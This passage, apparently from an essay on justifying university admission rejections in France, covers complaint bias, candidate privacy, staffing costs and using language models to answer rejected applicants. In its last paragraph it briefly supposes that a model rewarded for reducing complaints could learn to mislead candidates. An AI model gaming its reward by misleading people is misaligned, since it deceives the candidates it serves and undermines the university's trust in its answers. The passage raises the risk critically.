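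The complaints have the opposite bias, because they come disproportionately from candidates with very good records whose parents are well educated and believe in reward for merit. Appeals against first-year rejections also occur mostly at universities that adopted selection reluctantly. A candidate with average grades and no one to help her with a letter may think her rejection is just as unjust but not complain.

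The case study can't show that a better argument would have helped, because no candidate received one. A university could test this by offering a conversation to a randomly chosen half of its rejected candidates and having independent reviewers judge which rejections were wrong. Without such a test, the failure of the standard replies could equally mean that candidates need better arguments, that they need true reasons and a way to object, or that they need more places.

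A rejection of this kind is also harder to justify than a loan refusal. The bank compares our applicant's score with a fixed limit, so it can explain her refusal without mentioning anyone else. A department defending its choice of Ben over Chloé must discuss Ben, whose grades and personal statement are private. It could tell Chloé that she was 141st for 120 places and that everyone admitted had a higher average. That would protect Ben's privacy, but it would justify the decision only to someone who already accepts selection by averages.

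### The cost of talking to everyone

Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that French universities are short of staff and money, but say no more about it. As a rough estimate from their figures, a department that spent half an hour talking with each of 1,000 candidates would need 500 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's time at 35 hours a week. An hour for each of the 23,000 people who go to the regional commissions would occupy about 14 full-time staff for a year. The work would come in the summer, and finishing it in eight weeks would take about 82 people. France could afford this, although far more candidates might ask for a conversation if they knew it could make a difference.

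A challenge can make a difference only if the university can change its decision. By the time candidates complain, other people may have accepted the places. A course with 120 places could hold back three for candidates whose challenges succeed, but three others would have to wait for an answer until the challenges were settled. If it held back none, staff could explain the decision and sympathise but not admit anyone, and candidates would soon notice.

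Some of the demand is easier to meet. A university could publish the previous year's criteria and the grades of those admitted, so that candidates can judge which courses are realistic before they apply. A language model could answer many of the factual questions that follow a rejection, such as where the candidate ranked and which grades the department used. Górski thinks such models could write whole justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. A university would have to judge the model by the accuracy of its answers, because a model rewarded for reducing complaints could learn to mislead candidates. If Chloé finds that the law department has another student's grades in her file, a member of staff has to be able to correct the ranking before the places are filled.
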